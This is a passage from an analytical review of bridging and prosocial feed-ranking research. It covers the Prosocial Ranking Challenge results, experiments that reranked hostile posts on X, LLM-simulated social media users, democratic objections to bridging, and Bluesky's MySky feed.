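Only the decline in user experience remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A milder correction, which limits the share of false positives among the results declared significant, gives the same result. The rise in social trust was a secondary outcome with a p-value of about 0.03, so it wouldn't remain significant either.

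The correction is arguably too harsh on polarization. Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce it, and if it had been named in advance as the single main outcome, no correction would have been needed. But the preregistration lists ten primary outcomes without ranking them and doesn't mention a correction. Stray and colleagues report uncorrected results. The plan alone gives no reason to treat polarization differently from empathy or news knowledge, neither of which changed.

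The most quoted result, a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap on the feeling thermometer, is also the least certain. The likely range runs from a 3-degree narrowing to a 0.1-degree widening. The researchers compare the 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of rising polarization, but the likely range corresponds to between zero and five years.

### Which users, and for how long?

The effect on polarization shrank from −0.027 SD to −0.015 SD when the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the feeds changed, which might suggest that the result depended on X. But the effect did not change when they left out only those who had spent more than five minutes a week there, which kept 80% of the survey answers.

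Simple arithmetic on these figures gives a rough estimate for each group:

| Use of X before the feeds changed | Approximate effect on polarization |
|---|---|
| None | −0.015 SD |
| Up to 5 minutes a week | −0.052 SD |
| More than 5 minutes a week | −0.027 SD |

The largest estimated effect is for people who barely opened X, though the heaviest users should have changed most if the new feeds there had driven the result. The differences between these estimates are probably due to chance, and they don't show that the effect came from any one platform.

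Stray and colleagues describe the trial as lasting six months and suspect that it measured lasting effects, because users seem to take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm. But people in the *Add News* arm gave their follow-up answers an average of about 53 days after their feeds changed on X and Reddit, and people in the Jigsaw arms after about 82 days. These averages are under three months because about 60% of the answers came from the earlier survey, before the election. The final survey opened about three months after the contest winners' feeds started on X and Reddit, and about four months after the Jigsaw feeds started.

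The published analysis doesn't estimate the effect separately for each survey, but the researchers could do so to check whether it faded. They did not survey people after removing the extension, so the trial can't show whether attitudes returned to where they had been.

Dropout is unlikely to have biased the comparison between groups. Many people removed the extension within a week, but they still had their ordinary feeds then, so the new feeds can't have driven them away. Losing them does make the sample less typical of social media users. Later dropout could have biased the comparison, but the researchers found no significant difference between any arm and the control group in the share of people who answered a later survey.

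### The figures for time on each platform

The pooled results for active time seem to describe only the two Jigsaw arms, and so do those for likes, shares and other reactions. The published figures for reactions match to the last decimal place on every platform:

| Reactions per day | Published for all five arms | Published for the two Jigsaw arms | Simple average of the five arms |
|---|---|---|---|
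| Facebook | −0.242 | −0.242 | −0.190 |
| X | +0.413 | +0.413 | +0.200 |
| Reddit | −0.040 | −0.040 | +0.039 |
| All three | +0.131 | +0.131 | +0.048 |

The analysis of all five arms uses 1.64 million daily observations and the analysis of the Jigsaw arms uses 919,000, so a coincidence is very unlikely. The extra data should also have made the estimates more precise, but the standard error for time on Facebook is larger with five arms (0.131) than with two (0.120).

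The staggered start dates are the most likely cause, but this is an inference from the published formula. The researchers haven't confirmed it, and no correction seems to have appeared.

The simple average of the five arms is a rise of about 0.13 minutes a day in time spent on X, which is a better guide than the published 0.32. Nobody has published a standard error for that average, so the five feeds together may not have raised time on X at all. The preregistration also listed single-platform results only as a way to check whether the effect differed between platforms.

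The survey results don't seem to have the same fault, because their analysis doesn't match people by start date. The simple averages of the five arms are −0.026 SD for polarization and −0.037 SD for user experience, close to the published −0.027 and −0.038.

The groups already differed before the feeds changed, which is another reason for caution. Among people with data for X, the control group had averaged 6.5 minutes a day there and the others 5.6. On Facebook, the control group had averaged 10.4 minutes and the others 11.4. Neither difference was significant. But if part of each difference was temporary, it would have shrunk on its own, and the new feeds would have seemed to raise time on X and cut time on Facebook, which is the pattern the researchers reported. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Diverse Approval* was compared with the same control group and its users spent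 less time on X.

### Do bridging feeds reduce polarization?

Stray has since made a stronger claim about the trial than its results support. In AT Protocol's *MySky*, a September 2026 post about a new feed for the social network Bluesky, Stray writes that the team showed that "bridging feeds measurably reduce affective polarization". The post uses "bridging" for content that shows qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. The rankers closest to that description are the two from Jigsaw:

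| Rankers | Effect on polarization | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 SD | 0.43 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042 SD | 0.013 |
| Both together | −0.029 SD | 0.053 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 SD | 0.54 |

The combined result just misses significance at the 5% level, and the only ranker in the table with a significant effect also demoted hostile posts. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Stray's: a feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones probably made people slightly less polarized. The trial can't show how much of that effect came from promoting constructive posts.

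### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

The best evidence on demotion comes from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on X published in *Science*. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes the method and results.

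The team recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024. Only people whose "For You" feeds contained at least 5% political or social content could take part, and the researchers asked them to use X every day in a web browser. A browser extension left the feeds alone for three days and changed them for the next seven:

1. The extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where software picked out the political posts.
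2. A language model checked each of these for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties.
3. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a third of the political content and 10.6% of everything people saw.
4. In one experiment, the server moved all hostile posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the reader's own politics.

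Each experiment had its own control group, which saw feeds in the usual order. Feeds took about three seconds longer to open for everyone, including the control groups. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the study | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
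| Warmth towards the other party, survey after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |

All the differences in warmth, anger and sadness are statistically significant. The two results from the final survey are only a little below the 5% threshold, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.036. But they come from separate groups of people, and both are in the direction the researchers had predicted. Combining them by a standard method gives a p-value of about 0.003, which is much stronger evidence than the trial's result for polarization.

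Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts from view warmed people by about 2 degrees, yet adding only about a quarter more cooled them by slightly more than that, which is puzzling. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because they matched the reader's politics and so would mostly have attacked the other party. Both estimates also have wide margins of error. The true effect of removal could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

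The effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey, which asked people how they had felt while using social media over the past week. The survey took place the day after the feeds returned to normal, so the experiment doesn't show how long the extra warmth lasted. The experiment still offers much better evidence on emotions than the trial, which collected only about 2,300 answers about anger, sadness and disgust. Piccardi's team collected roughly 16,500, each with ratings of two emotions. The trial's failure to find an emotional effect is therefore only weak evidence against the effect they found.

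About three-quarters of participants said the changes had no noticeable effect on their experience, which makes it unlikely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Daily sessions, time spent, likes and reposts did not differ significantly between the treatment and control groups. A moderate loss of engagement is still possible, because people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group.

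### Are the two results really similar?

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1 and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results, but the two numbers measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the trial's 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between warmth towards each party. About half of that change came from people cooling towards their own side, so warmth towards the other party rose by about 0.7 degrees in the trial, a third of the effect on X. That rise wasn't significant on its own.

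The smaller figure is within Piccardi's margin of error, and there are good reasons to expect it. Participants in Piccardi's study spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, about a third of it among political posts, while people in the trial averaged about 8.5 minutes a day across all three platforms in the browser where the extension worked. The trial's figure is also an average across five rankers, only one of which demoted hostile posts.

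The studies aren't fully independent. Martin Saveski helped run the experiment on X and build *Diverse Approval*, and Michael Bernstein co-authored the study of X and judged the contest. The trial's extension was based on the one Piccardi's team built. This overlap doesn't make either result wrong, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the approach would be more convincing.

### Experiments with news and chronological feeds

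The idea behind *Add News* also has a precedent in an experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, published in 2021, in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets that leaned towards the other side. According to Stray and colleagues, this reduced polarization by 0.03 SD, or 0.96 degrees, compared with 0.044 SD for *Add News*. The two are only partly comparable, because Levy's participants chose to follow outlets from the other side, whereas *Add News* picked stories by topic from a balanced list. Stray and colleagues also cite evidence that news from a reader's own side can increase polarization, so a balanced supply could have weaker or mixed effects.

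The two rankers with significant results are therefore the ones that most resemble what worked in earlier experiments. This makes both results more credible than they would be based on their p-values alone.

Other changes to feeds have not affected polarization. In the 2026 *Nature* study by Gauthier and colleagues, switching X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change polarization. Meta's experiments around the 2020 election also found no effect from introducing chronological feeds, removing reshared posts, reducing content from like-minded sources or removing political advertisements.

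| Experiment | What changed | Result on the 100-degree thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Five prosocial feeds on three platforms | Gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down on X | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 |
| Levy | Subscriptions to opposing news outlets on Facebook | Polarization fell by 0.96 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed on X | No detectable change |
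| Meta, 2020 | Chronological feeds and other broad changes | No detectable change |

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge attributes the difference between its results and Meta's mainly to the algorithms Meta tested. The pattern in the table fits this explanation. A chronological feed reorders everything, but the Milli audit found that nearly as many of its political posts are angry as in an engagement-ranked feed. Piccardi's team directly changed where hostile posts appeared. However, the explanation came after the results, and an effect of 0.027 SD is so small that many experiments would miss it. The Challenge also had no chronological arm, so its own evidence doesn't establish that prosocial feeds do better than a chronological one.

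Treatments outside social media have larger immediate effects. In 2025, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood reviewed attempts to reduce hostility between the parties and found an average shift of 5.4 degrees. Most of these attempts were single events, such as watching a message or having a conversation. They raised serious doubts about whether the effects last and whether anyone could deliver such treatments to a whole population. Lelkes was also a judge of the ranking contest.

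Stray and colleagues argue that a feed avoids both problems because a platform can change it for everyone and leave the change in place. Their argument about scale is sound, since re-ranking a post takes little effort compared with arranging a conversation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge goes further on duration, calling the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The change can be permanent, but its effects may fade as people get used to it.

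### Tests on simulated users

Researchers can compare feeds more cheaply by testing them on simulated people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment with 13,835 artificial users, each simulated by a small OpenAI language model. Three of its five authors had worked on *Add News*.

At each of 20 steps, a simulated user received 40 real posts from X and decided which to like, repost or comment on and which accounts to follow. The researchers replaced some of the posts with reliable news. Without added news, about 1% of the simulated users' actions involved news. The share was 7.6% with two news posts at random positions, 12% with four at random positions, and 40.8% with two at or near the top of the feed.

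This suggests that *Add News* might be improved by placing fewer stories more prominently. But the simulation didn't test whether the ranker reduces polarization. Li and colleagues measured only engagement with news, and their simulated users had an age, a gender and a level of education but no political party. They didn't test any of the other four rankers.

The size of the effect may not carry over to people either. The model read all 40 posts at once and chose its actions in a single step, while a person scrolls and may stop at any point. The researchers compared the results for added news with an earlier experiment on human users and found effects in the same direction. They had no such comparison for the effect of position, which was the largest they found. They recommend using simulations only to choose which designs to test on people.

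### Would a whole platform see a larger effect?

Stray and colleagues expect that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of these feeds for everyone, because the extension didn't work on phones, people who are less polarized share less polarizing material, and a new ranking would change what politicians and journalists write.

The trial may have understated the effect because it couldn't change what people saw on their phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, so for some of them more than two-thirds of it was unaffected. If the effect grew in proportion to exposure, changing every feed a person sees would double the effect for someone who splits their time equally between phone and computer, and more than triple it for someone at the 30% minimum. The trial's 1.5 degrees would become 3 degrees for the first person and 5 for the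 second. Proportional growth is a generous assumption, though, because the first few hostile posts a person no longer sees may matter more than the next few hundred.

The argument about sharing concerns what happens between people. In the trial, participants were scattered among millions of users with ordinary feeds, so their friends went on posting as before. On a platform where everyone's feed had changed, each person's calmer posts might also calm others. Suppose the feed's direct effect is d, and each round of sharing passes on a fraction r of the previous round's effect:

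total effect = d + rd + r²d + … = d ÷ (1 − r)

The total would be twice the direct effect if r were 0.5, but only 11% larger than the direct effect if r were 0.1. Nobody has measured r for these feeds, but the trial suggests it is small, because thoroughly reordering people's feeds changed their attitudes by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. A change that small would probably alter what people share only slightly, and so would alter their friends' feeds far less than the rankers did.

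The researchers could test part of this with data they already have. They recorded 1.2 million posts and comments by participants, and preregistered the average toxicity of what people wrote as a secondary outcome. If participants with new feeds wrote no differently from the control group, sharing would have little effect to amplify. The researchers plan to report the results in a companion study.

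Changes in what politicians and journalists write could have a much larger effect, because they don't depend on first changing readers' attitudes. A senator who finds that insults no longer reach many people has a reason to stop posting them, even if readers are as partisan as before. Stray and colleagues call this a structural change, one that alters incentives instead of persuading people one at a time. The trial couldn't detect such a change because fewer than 7,000 people had new feeds, too few for any senator to notice a difference.

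But the direction of this effect is uncertain. Writers respond to what a ranker measures, so they might become more constructive or might only learn to write posts that a classifier scores as constructive. To find out, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities or regions and compare them with unchanged ones, because randomly chosen individuals are too few and too scattered to affect what anyone writes.

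A platform-wide change could also have larger drawbacks. The trial's best-supported survey result was that people reported slightly worse experiences. If changing feeds on phones tripled the effect on polarization, it might also triple that decline, from 0.038 to about 0.11 SD. Unlike participants, who were paid to keep the extension, ordinary users could leave the platform.

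## What are the objections to bridging, and what are the answers?

A platform that used bridging for all its users would influence which arguments reach the public and how people feel about their opponents, so most objections are about democracy rather than engineering. Some of the most probing objections come from supporters of bridging, notably Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) in *Bridging Systems*.

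### Would politics become bland?

*Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) responds to an early version of Ovadya's proposal, the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good for Democracy?* (2022). Clyde agrees that current feeds serve democracy badly but fears that bridging would treat disagreement as a fault to remove. A system that optimized hard enough for bridging would favour views that nobody opposes. Climate campaigners might have to soften their warnings, and some opinions would disappear from view. In Clyde's view, societies sometimes need extreme positions to move forward, so such a feed could protect the status quo.

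Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging doesn't mean bringing everyone to the centre. A reader can value an opponent's argument without accepting it, and platforms could let readers say so directly. In a laboratory experiment cited by Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, people were more willing to click "respect" than "like" on posts they disagreed with. Counting "respect" from both parties might therefore reward a forceful argument that few opponents would "like".

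This is a better defence of the goal than of the signals that platforms have used so far. Milli and Thorburn's team analysed links shared on Facebook and found that a simple version of bridging could push controversial topics down the feed. Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging might hamper activism, and that researchers still have to learn how to tell constructive from destructive conflict across a whole platform.

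### The case from peacebuilding

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri take the distinction between constructive and destructive conflict from peacebuilders, who try to reconcile hostile groups without force. Peacebuilders don't regard conflict as bad in itself, because people often need it to correct an injustice or hold the powerful to account. In constructive conflict, people fight over an issue but still see each other as legitimate opponents, whereas in destructive conflict they come to see the other side as an enemy.

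Destructive conflict tends to reinforce itself. One side's harsh words give the other grounds for mistrust, and each new attack confirms it. A dispute over a particular issue turns into a struggle against an immoral enemy, and conciliatory leaders lose influence to combative ones. This can happen long before anyone uses violence, so a platform acts too late if it only removes incitement.

Removing more posts wouldn't solve the problem, because much of the speech that escalates a conflict is ordinary and often useful, such as crime reports. Moderators also make more mistakes in some languages than in others, so in a conflict between language groups one side will always have grounds to complain of bias. The three authors also don't trust platforms to judge which side is right. They reject the suppression of all conflict as "authoritarian pacification" and want platforms to change what they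 reward, so that attacking opponents is no longer a good way to gain an audience.

Escalation doesn't always end in violence, and the paper acknowledges that strong institutions and trusted courts make violence less likely. Its argument for acting early is therefore strongest in countries without them.

### Shared prejudice and the choice of groups

Ovadya and Thorburn point out that if people on the left and right share a prejudice against a minority, a post expressing it would bridge the political divide. Suppose 5% of each party's supporters belong to an ethnic minority. Everyone in the minority and 20% of other people approve of a post complaining about discrimination. Nobody in the minority and half of other people approve of a post mocking that complaint. The table ranks the two posts by their lowest approval rate in any group.

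| Groups the platform compares | Complaint | Mockery | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 24% | 47.5% | Mockery |
| The minority and everyone else | 20% | 0% | Complaint |

A plain count of likes would also rank the mockery first, so bridging between the parties is no worse here. But it doesn't protect the minority either, unless somebody decides to count the minority as a group, which is a political decision that can't be derived from the formula.

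Ovadya and Thorburn suggest limiting the kinds of bridging a platform encourages. They also report the view that some divides shouldn't be bridged, because one side denies the other's rights. They leave open when bridging is appropriate, and warn that bridging one divide may deepen another.

Scoring the text instead of counting votes avoids having to choose groups, but it can also disadvantage minorities. Research cited in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* found that civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism.

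### Guaranteeing each group a place

In the same paper, Revel, Milli and colleagues propose a remedy called justified representation, which comes from the theory of electing committees. Suppose a platform has n users and room to highlight k comments. Any group of at least n ÷ k users who all approve of the same comment deserves representation. The selection meets this requirement if every such group has at least one member who approves of at least one highlighted comment.

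Their illustration has six users and three places, so any two people who like the same comment qualify. In a version about a campus protest, Ana, Ben and Cal are on the left, and Dee, Eli and Fay are on the right.

| Comment | Who approves | Lowest approval rate | Bridging picks | Representative ranking picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Everyone should feel safe here" | Ana, Dee | 33% | Yes | Yes |
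| B. "Both sides should calm down" | Ana, Dee | 33% | Yes | No |
| C. "Let's all listen more" | Ana, Dee | 33% | Yes | No |
| D. "The university should meet the protesters' demands" | Ben, Cal | 0% | No | Yes |
| E. "The university should discipline the protesters" | Eli, Fay | 0% | No | Yes |

Bridging fills all three places with comments that only Ana and Dee like. The other four people see nothing they agree with, and readers never learn what the argument is about. Representative ranking keeps one of those comments and adds one from each side.

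The platform doesn't have to label anyone as left or right, because the qualifying groups emerge from the approvals on each topic, which partly answers the objection about choosing groups. The method also works with any scoring rule, including engagement. Finding the best selection can take too long on a large platform, so Revel and colleagues use a shortcut. Their program adds comments until every qualifying group is represented, then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

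The guarantee may lower the total score. The researchers measure this as a price:

price = best total score without the guarantee ÷ best total score with it

In the example, the total falls from 1 to ⅓, a factor of 3, which is the largest possible drop for diverse approval with three places. The drop is smaller when people fall into a few groups and the members of each group all like at least one comment in common. If there are k places and g such groups, reserving a place for each group leaves k − g places for the top-scoring comments, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of k ÷ (k − g). For eight places and two groups, the limit is 1.33.

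Revel and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about campus protests. About 300 people had taken part in each of two sessions on Remesh, a tool for public consultations. The researchers selected eight comments per question under three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | People with no comment they approve of | After adding the guarantee | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
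| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API's bridging attributes | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

For diverse approval, the guarantee left far fewer people out and lowered the score by only about 6%. Perspective API did surprisingly well even without the guarantee, perhaps because well-written comments appeal to more kinds of people than the three political groups in the diverse approval rule. Another possible reason is that Remesh estimated most of the votes, and its estimates may favour long comments, which Perspective API also scores highly.

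The guarantee is weak, though. If 60 people like one set of comments and 40 like another, a selection of ten satisfies it with nine comments for the majority and one for the minority. Small groups may get nothing, because a group needs 12.5% of users to qualify when there are eight places, and a 5% minority would need at least 20 places. The rule also protects groups regardless of what they approve of, so if Ben and Cal agreed only on an insult, the insult would get a place.

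### Bridging within many communities

Thorburn has since worked on a more ambitious alternative. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, start from the idea that a person belongs to many communities at once, such as a union, a church and a profession, each with its own internal divisions. Their platform would work as follows:

1. **Find the communities.** It uses memberships that people declare and clusters of people who share attitudes.
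2. **Bridge and balance.** It favours posts that find agreement across a community's divisions. Where members disagree, it gives each side a fair share of attention.
3. **Label the posts.** Readers see in which communities a post is widely accepted and in which it is divisive.
4. **Change who pays.** People and communities pay subscriptions that give more weight to the content they value. With their consent, advertisers can target them in return for payment or extra weight. Creators also earn money or weight, and subsidies support new and underserved communities.

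Suppose a nurse belongs to a union that is divided over a strike. The feed might show a post about staffing levels and label it as common ground within the union because both factions support it. It would also show arguments for and against the strike, labelled as divisive.

The combination of bridging and balance comes from the Hutchins Commission, which set out principles for the American press in 1947. As Weyl and colleagues summarize them, news should be what a diverse society can agree on, and the press should represent divisive opinions fairly. The labels address a different problem, which is that people often mistake a post popular in their own circle for something most people believe. If members of a community can see what they all accept, and know that the others see it too, they can act on it together.

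Balance is a good answer to the objection that bridging makes feeds bland, because it keeps contested opinions visible. But whoever defines the communities would have a lot of power, and subscriptions could let rich communities buy attention. Subsidies might offset that advantage, but only if somebody paid for them and decided fairly who should receive them. The proposal is an untested design.

### Does anyone have a mandate to change attitudes?

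A bridging feed tries to change how citizens feel about each other, and a platform could introduce one without asking them. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that nobody has settled whether a platform can do this without manipulating people. Clyde compares bridging with assemblies in which a varied group of citizens spends several days discussing an issue. Assembly members often become less polarized too, but they have a moderator, can question experts, and leave with opinions they can endorse after reflection. People scrolling through a feed get only the output of a calculation they took no part in and may not be able to inspect.

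Ovadya replies that no ranking is neutral, and that each rests on a disputable idea of what is legitimate. Engagement-based ranking gives people what they want, though most people would rather not crave something they are addicted to. A chronological feed is appealingly simple, and letting users choose their own ranking suits people who put individual freedom first. Ovadya is right that the usual defaults need justifying as much as bridging does, but this doesn't entitle a company to encourage whatever attitudes it likes.

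Ovadya's answer to that problem is "platform democracy", in which a representative sample of the people affected would hear from experts and interested parties, then decide what the ranking should reward. South Korea has used such an assembly on nuclear policy, and France on climate change. Ovadya wouldn't leave the choice to elected politicians, who could use it to entrench themselves, or to companies, which have political allies to protect. According to a complaint in a leaked Facebook document, the company's policy staff often blocked changes that would hurt politically sensitive people.

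Ovadya accepts that an assembly might reject bridging, but wants platforms to use it as the default until one decides, arguing that engagement-based ranking is no better justified as a starting point. If no assembly ever meets, the company will have made the choice itself.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri also want society to decide what counts as constructive conflict. They compare platforms to buildings, whose designers follow public safety standards instead of inventing their own. Outsiders would help choose the measures, and researchers and regulators could then check a platform's results against them.

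### Could people fake approval from the other side?

Ovadya and Thorburn expect people to try to manipulate bridging-based ranking with fake accounts. They say that existing algorithms face the same threat and that similar safeguards may work, but they don't know whether bridging would be easier or harder to manipulate.

One safeguard is to make accounts earn trust before they can reach a large audience. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri report that Facebook used PageRank, a measure of reputation, to limit how far posts could spread, and that this reduced misinformation. But such limits can also restrict the reach of a new protest movement, because it too starts without a reputation.

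A platform could also misuse the technology. If its scores were reversed, software that identifies posts likely to reduce hostility could identify posts likely to increase it. Ovadya and Thorburn say that developing bridging may be worthwhile only if the risk of this misuse is low enough.

### What happens on simulated platforms?

Simulations can show what might happen if everyone on a platform had the same feed, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not show. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) created 500 artificial users from real people's answers to an American election survey. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, played each user for roughly one simulated day in July 2020. On three versions of the platform, the users shared news stories, liked posts and wrote comments. The proportions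 below come from the study's index of contact between the parties.

| How the feed ranked posts | Toxicity score | Comments that crossed party lines | Likes that crossed party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular from followed accounts | 0.09 | 6% | 2% |
| Most popular from anyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Most liked by the author's political opponents | 0.07 | 67% | 41% |

Showing users popular posts from everyone increased both contact between the parties and toxicity. The bridging feed produced the most contact and the least toxicity. Some of the extra contact follows directly from the ranking rule, because the feed promoted posts that opponents had already liked. The low toxicity is more interesting, but the users were language models, which tend to be politer than people, and they did not try to game the algorithm.

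Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, reached a gloomier conclusion with another 500 artificial users, who could also choose whom to follow. Without reforms, only about 8% of follower links crossed party lines, and the most popular tenth of users had at least 75% of all followers. More partisan users were slightly more popular. The researchers then tried six reforms, including a bridging feed that favoured posts with high Perspective API scores for empathy and reasoning.

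Bridging was the only reform that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and popularity. It raised the share of follower links across party lines to about 13%, but it also concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts. A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly but increased the advantage of partisan users. Showing people more posts from their opponents changed little. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that the problem has a deeper cause than ranking. People repost what provokes them, reposts win followers for the author, and those followers see and repost more of the same.

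The two simulations don't contradict each other, because one ranked posts by opponents' likes and the other by the posts' wording. The later one also re-ranked only half of each feed. There was little partisan advantage for bridging to remove, since the correlation between partisanship and number of followers averaged 0.11 before any reform.

### Does less hostility protect democracy?

Many people worry about affective polarization because they think that someone who despises the other party will excuse their own party's attacks on democracy. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, put this to the test in five experiments. Four of them used a trust game:

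1. Another player, apparently a supporter of the other party, received some money and could send part of it to the participant.
2. The amount sent tripled, and the participant could return some of it.
3. Over three rounds, some participants always received a large share and others always received nothing. The researchers led them to believe that the other player had decided mainly on the basis of party.

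The fifth experiment corrected people's misconceptions about the other party and asked them to think about a friend who supported it.

In experiments involving 12,341 people, Broockman and colleagues reversed the equivalent of three decades of change in affective polarization. Meeting generous opponents made people feel much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable with the idea of mixing with its supporters. It didn't change their support for democratic norms or bipartisanship, or how they judged their own representative in Congress after seeing how that person had voted.

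A serious objection to bridging is that reducing partisan hostility may not protect democracy. The feed changes tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reversed about two and a half years' worth of growth in hostility but had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence. Lower hostility might even come with other harms. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an intervention that reduced animosity between the parties but increased support for partisan violence.

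Other researchers disagree. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021), in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, link hostility between the parties to weaker support for principles such as checks and balances. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies by Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues. They told some participants that political opponents often have a lot in common and asked them to name three similarities. This reduced polarization by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. These participants also became less willing to discriminate against opponents, more supportive of democratic principles and readier to compromise.

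But the exercise had no effect in the United States. Berntzen suggests that American polarization may have become too high for an experiment to reduce. That can't explain why Broockman's team found no change in support for democratic norms, because they did reduce polarization. The exercise may also have encouraged tolerance directly, in which case the improvements elsewhere didn't depend on warmer feelings. The evidence from Broockman's team is more relevant to American feeds.

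Broockman and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and they reduced hostility more successfully than they increased it, so a further rise could still do damage. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that escalation takes years and often works through a few vulnerable people, which short studies of average users would miss. They may be right, but people could use the same argument to dismiss almost any null result.

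Bridging may also reduce hostility without addressing a cause of it. *Beyond Observational Relationships*, a ten-country experiment, found that disputes over policy cause affective polarization, and no ranking can settle those disputes. Even so, people may value a less hostile feed for its own sake. Broockman's participants felt more comfortable with the idea of dealing with the other party's supporters, which could matter to families and colleagues who vote differently, whether or not it strengthens anyone's commitment to democracy.

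## Can a prosocial feed be offered to the public?

The trial's feeds went offline in February 2025, when the team began removing its browser extension. Stray has since built a feed with Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, and anyone with an account on the social network Bluesky can use it. *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) explains that the feed's original name, GreenEarth, was a pun on building infrastructure for Bluesky, but most people thought the feed was about climate change. The feed became MySky in August 2026, while the research project behind it, based at Berkeley and Georgetown, kept the old name.

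Unlike Facebook and X, Bluesky lets outsiders supply the ranking. It runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that separates people's posts and followers from the software that displays them. A developer can set up a "feed generator", a service that selects and orders posts for the Bluesky app to show. Users can subscribe to as many feeds as they like and switch between them without losing their followers.

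People choose MySky and can alter its ranking, which partly answers the objection that nobody gave platforms a mandate to change citizens' attitudes. But because people have to choose it, the feed reaches only those who want it.

### How MySky builds a feed

MySky works in much the same way as the recommender systems of large platforms, but its users can see and change the settings at each stage:

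1. **Finding posts.** The software draws on four sources. In a screenshot published by DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, accounts the user follows supply 30% of the posts, and posts those accounts liked supply 20%. Authors and topics the user has liked before supply 25%, and popular posts from across the network supply the rest. Raising one share lowers the others. Users can also limit the feed to the last few hours or extend it to a whole week.
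2. **Predicting engagement.** A "two-tower" model estimates how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it or follow its author. One half of the model turns the user into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for the post, and the model compares the two lists.
3. **Scoring constructiveness.** Classifiers based on Google's Perspective API score how the post is written.
4. **Combining the scores.** The software merges the two scores into one number, giving them equal weight unless the user changes the settings. There is also a slider for politics.
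5. **Adding variety.** Penalties for repeated authors and topics stop one person or news story from filling the screen.

A panel headed "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how the scores and penalties affected its position. X has also published its weights, but users can't change them.

### Moving the constructiveness slider

Suppose MySky has found two posts for the same person. Post A is a joke at a senator's expense. In post B, a teacher describes what happened after a school banned phones and asks parents who opposed the ban what they would have done. If the software simply adds the weighted scores, the formula is:

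score = engagement weight × engagement + constructiveness weight × constructiveness

The table uses illustrative scores and leaves the engagement weight at 0.5.

| Constructiveness weight | Post A (engagement 0.8, constructiveness 0.2) | Post B (engagement 0.5, constructiveness 0.7) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 | 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46 | Tie |
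| 0.1 | 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42 | 0.25 + 0.07 = 0.32 | A |

The teacher's post comes first at any constructiveness weight above 0.3. Only the ratio between the two weights affects the order, so doubling both would not change it. The penalties for repetition come afterwards, so post B could still drop if the feed already contained several posts about phones in schools.

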